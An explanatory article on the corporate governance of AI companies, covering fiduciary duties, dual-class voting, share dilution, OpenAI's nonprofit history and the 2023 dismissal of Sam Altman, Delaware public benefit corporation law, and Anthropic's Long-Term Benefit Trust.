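# Corporate governance of founder-controlled AI companies: fiduciary duties, nonprofit missions and shareholder dilution

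## Who owes duties to whom in a company, a charity and a public benefit corporation

Corporate governance is the law and private rules that determine who runs a company, whose interests they must serve, and who can sue them if they fail to. It matters for AI because a handful of companies build the most capable systems, and most of them answer to a founder with special voting rights, a board with a charitable or public purpose, or both. Elon Musk controls the rocket company SpaceX, which acquired his AI developer xAI in February 2026, and also runs the carmaker Tesla. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seven co-founders share power with a trust that picks most of the directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a charity appoints the board.

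Almost nobody inside SpaceX can stop Musk, its controlling founder, from changing the company's purpose or moving its value elsewhere. Before the company listed its shares, overseers of investment funds pointed out in a letter that only holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director (Fortune, 2026). Musk holds most of that class, so he cannot be removed without his own vote. The remaining check is the law, which works only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. In the United States, company law comes mainly from the states. Most of the largest companies have chosen Delaware, where the Court of Chancery decides such cases without a jury. Courts elsewhere often follow its rulings.

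### Shares, votes and directors

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. A share ordinarily carries a vote and a claim on the company's profits and assets. Shareholders use their votes to elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves large decisions. Shareholders vote on only a few other matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter, the founding document that sets the rights of each class of share.

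A charter can separate voting power from economic ownership. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share, the kind the public buys, carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) goes further, providing for a single Class F share that has 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. The co-founders hold this share through a joint company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that a co-founder could give away 98% of his ordinary shares and keep his say over how the Class F share is voted.

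Such arrangements leave the public with most of the financial risk and little say, and large investors have fought them for years, mostly without success. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that multiple classes improve returns, because the founders of the most sought-after companies are the ones who can insist on extra votes.

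Ordinary voting rules can protect a founder too. Tesla has one class of shares, but its directors serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some of them each year. Certain changes also need a supermajority of all outstanding shares. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*, reports that 39.4% of outstanding shares supported a 2025 attempt to loosen these rules, on a turnout of 73.6%. The attempt failed even though more than half of the participating shares supported it.

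### Care, loyalty and control

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties because they manage property that belongs largely to other people. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate as a reasonably careful person would. Directors seldom pay damages for breaching it, because Delaware courts require gross negligence and a Delaware statute lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages for careless decisions. The duty of loyalty requires directors and officers to put the interests of the company and its shareholders before their own. For example, a director may not sell the company his own property at an inflated price or take for himself a business opportunity that belongs to it. A charter cannot exempt directors from damages for disloyalty, which is one reason lawsuits against founders are nearly always about loyalty.

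An ordinary shareholder owes the other shareholders no duties and may vote in his own interest. A controlling shareholder who uses his power over the company owes loyalty to it and to its minority shareholders, much as a director does. A shareholder has control if he holds a majority of the votes or the right to elect most of the directors. For shareholders with neither, Delaware's courts long looked at how far the directors depended on the shareholder and whether he directed the company, or the deal in dispute, in practice, so the size of his stake was a poor guide. The Court of Chancery found that Musk, with about 22% of Tesla, controlled the company when its board set his 2018 pay. Yet Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Parses ‘Control’ as Musk, SB 21 Appeals Loom* (2025) describes a decision in which the same court held that an investor with 41% had not controlled the transaction at issue. Delaware's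 legislature narrowed the definition in March 2025. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board now counts as a controller only if he has at least a third of the voting power and also the power to manage the company's business, so a 22% stake is no longer enough, whatever influence comes with it.

Courts leave most business decisions alone because judges know less about business than directors do, and because directors would take few risks if every loss led to a trial. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that the directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who cannot rebut that presumption loses, however badly the decision turned out. The rule would protect a board that spent billions on data centres that later stood idle, as long as the board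 informed itself properly and no director stood to gain personally.

Courts may drop that presumption when the people behind a decision also had a stake on the other side of it. The strictest review is entire fairness, under which the defendants must usually prove that both the process and the price were fair. In 2016, Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar-panel installer, for about $2.6 billion in Tesla shares. Musk was SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder. The Tesla shareholders who sued him argued for entire fairness, while Musk denied that he controlled Tesla and claimed the protection of the business judgment rule. In *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, the judge, Slights (2022), applied entire fairness without deciding whether it was required. He found that the process had flaws but that Tesla had paid a fair price, and he ruled for Musk. Courts may also review a deal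 less strictly if the company gave independent directors or the minority shareholders the power to refuse it, though the tests for this have changed more than once.

### Who may sue, and who gets the money

When a founder takes value out of a company, the injured party is often the company itself, but the founder and his board normally decide whether it sues. A shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, but must first ask the directors to bring the claim, or show that asking would be futile because too many of them have a conflict of interest. Any recovery goes to the company, so the shareholder benefits only through the value of his shares, as do all the other shareholders, including the founder. If a controller who owns 40% of a company pays it $100 million in damages, $40 million of that value still belongs to him through his shares.

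A direct suit concerns harm to the shareholders themselves, as when a board misleads them before a vote or a buyer forces them out at too low a price. The recovery goes to them, often through a class action, and they need not first ask the board to sue. Since *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), Delaware's courts have distinguished direct from derivative claims by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. The answer is not always obvious, and shareholders often plead both, as they did over SolarCity. The classification can decide a case because, for example, a shareholder who loses his shares in a merger generally also loses the right to continue a derivative suit.

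### The two meanings of dilution

Dilution is the fall in a holder's share of votes or of value when a company issues new shares. A shareholder can lose voting power without losing value. For example, an investor owns ten of the 100 shares in a company worth $1,000, so each share is worth $10. The company then sells 25 new shares to an outsider, bringing the total to 125.

| | New shares sold at $10 | New shares sold at $2 |
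|---|---|---|
| Cash the company receives | $250 | $50 |
| Value of the company afterwards | $1,250 | $1,050 |
| Value of each share | $10.00 | $8.40 |
| The investor's share of votes | 8%, down from 10% | 8%, down from 10% |
| Value of the investor's ten shares | $100, as before | $84, down from $100 |
| The outsider's gain | nothing | $160 |

If the new shares sell at full price, the existing investor owns a smaller percentage of a more valuable company and loses nothing. If they sell at $2, the outsider pays $50 for shares worth $210, and the old shareholders lose the $160 difference, or $1.60 a share. In general, if a company has *n* shares worth *v* each and issues *m* more at a price *p*, every old share loses *m*(*v* − *p*)/(*n* + *m*).

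A merger paid in stock follows the same arithmetic. Suppose the company issues its 25 new shares to buy a business that the board values at $250 but is really worth $50. The result is the same as in the right-hand column. The key figure is now the exchange ratio, the number of the buyer's shares given for each share of the acquired company. If one founder owns 20% of the buyer and 60% of the acquired business, he loses $32 as a shareholder of the buyer and gains $96 as a seller. His net gain is $64, at the expense of the buyer's other shareholders, and he gets it without drawing a salary or selling a share for cash.

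An overpriced deal between two of a founder's companies enriches him through his shares only if he owns a larger fraction of the seller than of the buyer. When Tesla bought SolarCity, Musk owned about 22% of each company, so an inflated price would have gained him almost nothing through his shares. The plaintiffs argued that he was rescuing a failing investment held by him and his family.

In Delaware, a claim that a company issued its shares too cheaply is normally derivative. The company received too little, so any recovery goes to it, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Brookfield Asset Management v. Rosson* (2021).

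Founders can keep their share of the vote even when new shares dilute their economic stake. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20, 2026 that it had closed its public offering, in which investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Class A holders together can never cast more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many more shares the company issues. New shares therefore dilute the votes of existing Class A holders and leave the founders with 50.1%.

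### Charities and public benefit corporations

A charity has no shareholders or other owners, nobody may take its profits, and its board commonly chooses its own successors. Its directors owe duties of care and loyalty, as company directors do, but in service of the charity's purpose, and the law ties its assets to that purpose. The charity may pay staff reasonable salaries, own a business, or sell property at a fair price, but it may not give its assets to insiders or spend them on something else. If someone gave property for a particular charitable use, a court may find a charitable trust, which obliges whoever holds the property to use it that way.

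A charity has no shareholders, so nobody can bring a shareholder's suit. The state attorney general normally enforces the charity's purpose on the public's behalf. Few others have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, and whether a donor has it became a central issue when Musk sued OpenAI. A charity therefore has fewer people watching it than a listed company does. Shareholders' lawyers look for cases because a successful suit can earn them large fees, while an attorney general has a limited staff and many other duties. Still, the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing OpenAI's change of structure, and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity at the top of the group, made commitments in connection with those reviews.

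A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that the directors must weigh against profit. Anthropic's directors, for example, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

### Who controls five AI companies

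| Company | Legal form | State | Who elects the board | Founder's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | No controlling block; Sam Altman reportedly took no equity in the October 2025 change of structure |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | A trust elects four of seven directors; the general vote elects three | Seven co-founders jointly: 50.1% of the general vote (November 2026) |
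| SpaceX, which holds xAI | Ordinary corporation | Texas | Class B holders elect a majority; all voting shareholders elect the rest | Musk: about 83.6% (forecast for the June 2026 listing) |
| Tesla | Ordinary corporation | Texas | All shareholders, for staggered three-year terms | Musk: about 13%, before pay awards that could raise it to about 25% |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware (as of 2025) | All shareholders, with ten votes for each Class B share | Zuckerberg: about 60% (May 2026) |

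"Founder control" describes Musk and Zuckerberg closely. According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), Musk alone can elect and remove the Class B directors, and he also decides the remaining seats as long as he holds more than half of all votes. SpaceX also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from needing a majority of independent directors. Zuckerberg owns only about 13% of Meta but casts about 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026).

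Musk's control of Tesla is less clear-cut. He wrote in early 2024 that he wanted about 25% of the votes, enough to be influential while still allowing others to overturn him. He has had less than that, and his hold on Tesla rests on his position as chief executive and on directors with ties to him. One of them, Ira Ehrenpreis, chairs the committee that sets executive pay and joined SpaceX's board in February 2026, as Lambert notes. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that both boards formed special committees of directors in October 2026 to explore a merger.

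Anthropic's founders have a majority of the general vote but not of the board. The final prospectus assigns three board seats to the general vote and four to the trust (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders' share decides the general vote whenever they agree on how to cast it. This split seems to give the trust control of the company, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders largely to run it indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

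OpenAI is only loosely founder-controlled. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the business when the new structure took effect in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. The Foundation also has a separate right to appoint all the directors of the business and replace them at any time, so new shares can dilute its stake without weakening its control. Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, reportedly took no shares in the new company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He is one of several directors on the Foundation's board and has no votes of his own that could keep him in office. The board of the original nonprofit dismissed him in November 2023, though he returned within days.

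## OpenAI under its nonprofit board, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began as a charity with no for-profit subsidiary. By late 2023, the charity controlled a business reportedly worth more than $80 billion. Documents from those years later became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Promises and donations

The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on December 8, 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes a copy of the certificate of incorporation. Under the certificate, the charity's specific purpose was to fund AI research and to help develop and distribute AI technology. The technology was to benefit the public, and OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate irrevocably dedicated the charity's property to these purposes and barred directors, officers and other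 private persons from benefiting from its income or assets. If OpenAI dissolved, its remaining assets had to go to another nonprofit or to a government for public use.

The dedication of property was absolute, but the words "seek to" and "when applicable" left the directors free to keep a model closed. OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020, as it acknowledged in a court motion (OpenAI, 2025). The purpose became to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, benefits all of humanity. The amendment also replaced the open-source promise with a commitment to seek to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit.

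The bylaws gave the directors sole control, so donors, employees and investors had no vote. The directors were the charity's only members, elected one another by majority vote, and could remove a fellow director without giving a reason.

The founders went further in public than in the certificate. In its announcement, which named Musk and Altman as co-chairs, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said it would share any patents with the world. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the statement that day, including a hope that AI would spread as widely "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits the word "safely". According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI wrote in its 2016 application for tax exemption that it planned no joint ventures with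 for-profit organisations and no role in developing commercial products.

The announcement also mentioned $1 billion in commitments from backers, most of which never arrived. OpenAI's tax filings show about $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. Musk gave about $38 million of that, according to the January 2026 order that FindLaw published as *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*. He made quarterly gifts of $5 million during 2016 and 2017 and paid $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. Much of the money passed through intermediaries, first a charity linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator and then donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants from money they no longer own. This later gave OpenAI grounds to argue that Musk had no right to sue.

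### The struggle for control, 2017 to 2018

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk and the co-founder Greg Brockman that building AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. A charity like OpenAI could not expect to raise that much from donations. After a meeting, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be, and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The four founders then spent six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

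Musk wanted to run the company, and his emails and messages, which OpenAI (2024) published in response to his lawsuit, show that he asked for more than half of the shares and the right to appoint four of the first seven directors. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew to sixteen. In mid-September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for this purpose.

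Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting Musk's terms. On September 20 they wrote to him that the terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even if he now said he would give it up. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. Musk replied within minutes: "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

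Brockman's private notes complicate OpenAI's account. On November 6, 2017, he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts and argued that "committed" referred to a particular offer from Musk. He wanted two more board seats, a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would stay for some time, and an agreement not to recruit staff away. They never accepted it. The longer extracts support OpenAI's argument, since Brockman also planned to tell Musk that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. But Altman and Brockman had assured Musk's side in September that they wanted to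 continue as a nonprofit. Musk had himself been happy with a for-profit company while he expected to control it.

Musk next proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow", but the others declined. On January 31, 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and three weeks later he resigned from the board. Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm that August and a draft announcement the following March. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or how much the charity was about to transfer.

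### The capped-profit company

The structure that OpenAI (2019) announced in March 2019 was meant to raise private money while leaving the charity's board in charge. It worked as a chain:

1. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., owned and controlled a small company, OpenAI GP LLC.
2. That company was the general partner of OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. A general partner manages a partnership's business.
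3. Investors and employees became limited partners. They had a claim on profits up to a cap, but did not choose the management.
4. OpenAI later added a subsidiary, OpenAI Global LLC, to take Microsoft's largest investment. The charity's company managed that as well.

A majority of the charity's directors could therefore control the whole group, however much money outsiders invested. The charity moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the for-profit arm, so its authority over the work now depended on this chain of control.

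Investors in OpenAI accepted terms that put its mission ahead of their returns. A notice at the front of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the group's holding companies, placed the duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit, and it could reinvest all its cash without owing its members anything. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes a further warning from OpenAI Global's operating agreement, that investors would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Such terms carry legal weight because Delaware gives partnerships and limited liability companies far more freedom than corporations to change their managers' duties by contract. An investor who had signed them would struggle to sue the board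 for putting safety before revenue.

OpenAI also had rules for conflicts of interest on the charity's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might diverge, including decisions on payouts.

The cap limited how much an investor could ever receive. For the first investors it was 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected lower multiples later. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, on which the cap applies once returns reach $1 billion:

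| Investor's share of profits before the cap | Investor receives | Charity receives from that share |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

An OpenAI representative testified that the partnership's total cap was "north of $250 billion", and that investors and employees had to receive that much before the charity shared in the residual returns. The charity had full control from the start, but it would share in the profits only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable businesses in history.

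Microsoft supplied most of the early capital. The January 2026 order sets out the terms:

| Date | Investment | Cap on Microsoft's return | Main commercial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion (20 times) | Exclusive supply of cloud computing; a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one model |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion (6 times) | More supercomputers for OpenAI; wider commercial rights |
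| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion (6 times), rising 20% a year from January 2025 | More computing capacity; further rights to OpenAI's technology |

The multiples fell, as OpenAI had predicted, but the yearly increase weakened the cap. Ten such increases turn $60 billion into about $372 billion.

Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and would refuse any licence that ran against its mission. When Altman described a planned commercial venture in March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about it. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

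Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but it had contracts with OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft's computers. In February 2022, Altman sent Microsoft restructuring plans that included removing the nonprofit "from formal control", partly to reduce the risk that a charity was improperly benefiting private parties.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and two outsiders, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", but gave almost no detail. The charity's rules gave the directors this power, and investors had no vote to block them.

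Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, wrote soon afterwards that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that they had wanted to slow its work. Newsday reported that in video testimony for the 2026 trial she described "a pattern of behavior" and no single cause, and said one starting point was Sutskever confiding his own concerns. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about those concerns for about a year by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

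Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she believed this was untrue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She also complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). If her account is right, the directors, who relied on management for most of what they knew, had grounds to doubt what Altman told them.

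Altman disputed this. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of misunderstandings, said he had not known of some of the accusations, and criticised how the board had handled his removal.

The board lost control of events over one weekend. Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview with Murati. The threat was credible because California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Murati became interim chief executive and began working to bring Altman back. The board then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter, and Sutskever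 signed it too, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

Musk had been right in 2017 about the power of leaving. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, the charity would have kept its legal control, code and contracts but had almost nobody to use them. The directors could have accepted that loss, because they owed their duty to the charitable purpose rather than to investors. But they would have had to believe that the mission was better served with the former staff working inside Microsoft, where no charity's board had any say.

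Investors and employees also had money at stake, because they were expecting a sale of existing shares that valued the business at $80 billion to $90 billion. Aprill and colleagues argue that the protest would have meant more if employees had not stood to profit from the sale. They conclude that Altman, not the board, seemed to be in charge. Murati's explanation, which she repeated in June 2026, is different. She says OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without him. Both explanations can be true, and her conduct suggests that staff could distrust Altman and still want him back.

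Altman returned after five days. He testified that he came back because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions for returning, which according to California Insider included removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the board.

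The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion in removing him, but that his conduct had not required it. They did not attribute the removal to worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman rejoined the board that month.

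Toner had likewise said the issue was supervision, but Murati's testimony about the safety review makes it harder to separate supervision from safety. The published summary is also weak evidence, because it came from a board formed as part of Altman's return and omitted the underlying interviews. Several of the participants testified under oath at the trial, but it did not settle whose account was right. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jury heard hours of testimony about the dismissal and then decided the case on the statute of limitations alone.

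## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust, 2013 to 2026

Delaware's legislature created the public benefit corporation in 2013 for businesses that want to write a mission into their charters. Anthropic, whose seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, took this form when it started in 2021. Musk's xAI chose Nevada's version in 2023 and gave it up about a year later. OpenAI's founders had instead attached a business to a charity through a chain of companies, and that business adopted the Delaware form in October 2025.

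Directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot openly put a mission ahead of the shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, adopted a defensive share plan against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's culture of community service. The Court of Chancery struck the plan down because directors of a for-profit company may not try to keep it from benefiting its shareholders financially. Ordinary directors can still pay for safety research or give to charity, but unlike directors of a public benefit corporation, they need a plausible argument that shareholders gain in the long run.

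### Delaware's statute

Sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, in the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, set out the rules. Section 361 applies the rest of company law to these corporations except where the subchapter changes it. Directors therefore still owe duties of care and loyalty, and a controlling founder who sells his own property to the company must still justify the deal. Section 368 leaves the law for all other companies unchanged.

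Under section 362, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit and state in its heading that the company is a public benefit corporation. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The section lists examples, from artistic to technological, but sets no minimum size for the benefit and no standard for how precisely the charter must describe it. Anthropic's commitment to develop advanced AI responsibly, for example, leaves its directors to decide what counts as responsible.

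Section 363 of Delaware's General Corporation Law bars a nonprofit without shareholders from merging with a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's charity therefore could not merge into the new company in 2025, and it remains a separate entity above the business in the corporate structure.

The original Section 363, which the Delaware General Assembly passed in 2013, required a company to get the approval of 90% of its shares to become a public benefit corporation and two-thirds to stop being one. It also gave some objecting shareholders appraisal rights, which let them have a court value their shares and make the company buy them. The legislature had removed all these conditions by 2020. A company can now drop its mission in the same way as it makes most other charter changes. The board proposes an amendment and holders of a majority of the votes approve it, so a founder with that majority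 and a friendly board needs nobody else's consent.

Section 365 sets out the directors' central duty, which is to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. It gives none of the three priority. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is close to the business judgment rule, applied to a wider set of goals.

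Suppose a company finishes a model that sometimes gives dangerous help with biology, and delaying its release by six months to fix it would cost $20 billion in revenue. Directors who study the problem and have no personal conflict of interest could lawfully delay the release. They could probably also release the model with partial safeguards, as long as a sensible person might agree with that decision. The statute protects the board from shareholders who object to either choice, whether they want more profit or more caution.

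Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. Shareholders of an ordinary company could attack a commitment of that size as a waste of their money, but Anthropic's directors can defend it as part of the balance a public benefit corporation must strike.

Two further provisions protect directors. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing profit against the mission, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. A director with billions of dollars in stock can therefore count as disinterested when he decides whether to release a profitable but risky model. And if a director without a conflict strikes the balance badly, the law does not treat his failure as disloyalty or bad faith in deciding whether he owes damages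 or can have his legal costs repaid, unless the charter says otherwise. The usual charter clause that exempts directors from damages for carelessness will then cover him. A successful plaintiff could still ask the court to block or undo a decision, but could seldom recover damages from the directors.

Shareholders learn about the balance mainly from the company itself. Under sections 364 and 366, share certificates and meeting notices must identify it as a public benefit corporation. At least every two years, it must also send shareholders a report that contains:

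- the board's objectives for promoting the benefit and the interests of affected people;
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
- facts about the company's success under those standards;
- an assessment of that success.

The board sets the standards for measuring the company's public benefit and judges whether the company meets them. The company does not have to publish the report or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it.

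### Who can enforce the balance

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, owning $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. The limit applies to both direct and derivative suits, but the holder of a single share can still bring an ordinary self-dealing claim.

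Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 greatly reduced the stake a shareholder needed to sue. At the valuation reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), a 2% stake would have cost $30 billion. After the listing, a plaintiff needed about 24,100 shares at the offering price, or about 17,900 at the first day's opening price of $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Many pension funds and some wealthy individuals can meet that requirement. A public benefit corporation that stays private remains subject to the 2% rule, and its few large holders usually have other ways to press the board.

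Section 367 preserves the other conditions for derivative suits, including the rule that the plaintiff must have owned stock when the challenged decision was made, so an activist cannot always wait for a breach and then buy shares. A shareholder with $2 million in stock also has to persuade a judge that no sensible person would have approved the decision, and if the suit is derivative, any money recovered goes to the company. A shareholder who cares about returns therefore has little reason to sue, though one who cares about the mission may do so.

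Outsiders harmed when a company abandons its mission can do almost nothing under this statute. They cannot sue under section 367 without owning shares, and under section 365 directors owe no duty to anyone based on that person's interest in the public benefit. People injured by a reckless release can bring a negligence or consumer claim, but the promise in the charter gives them no extra right. The subchapter also gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balancing requirement. Delaware's general corporation law allows the attorney general to ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, but revocation is too drastic for most disputes about a mission.

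### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The public benefit corporation form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public, as Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company therefore changed who elects its directors. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". In 2023, when its Series C funding round closed, it amended its charter to give a special class of stock, Class T, to a trust with five trustees.

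Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. It has the same purpose as Anthropic, and its trustees must use their powers to make the company responsibly balance profit, the interests of the people it affects, and its mission. According to the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Their main power is to elect and remove directors.

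The trust's power to elect directors grew in stages tied to time and fundraising, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed. On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which brought its appointees to four of the board's seven seats.

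The trust's majority lasted only weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. For more than four months, the trust had the right to a majority but did not use it. That left six directors, three from the trust and three elected by shareholders, so votes could tie. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the board was supposed to supervise, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest.

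The trust kept its powers in the public company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's Class T stock generally elects and removes a majority of the authorised directors, but it has no vote on general matters and no claim on profits. Since a reverse split in September 2026, there has been only one Class T share. The trust therefore seems unable to sue over the balancing duty itself, because one unlisted share with no economic rights doesn't meet the threshold of 2% of the company or $2 million in value. If the trustees think the board has betrayed the mission, they would have to replace directors instead.

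Almost all the people have changed since 2023:

| Trustees in 2023 | Trustees in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, Clinton Health Access Initiative (chair) | Shah (chair) |
| Jason Matheny, RAND Corporation | Richard Fontaine, Center for a New American Security |
| Kanika Bahl, Evidence Action | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | Christopher Stubbs, Harvard physicist |
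| Zach Robinson, Effective Ventures US | Vacant |

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, also served for part of 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, and Stubbs joined in October.

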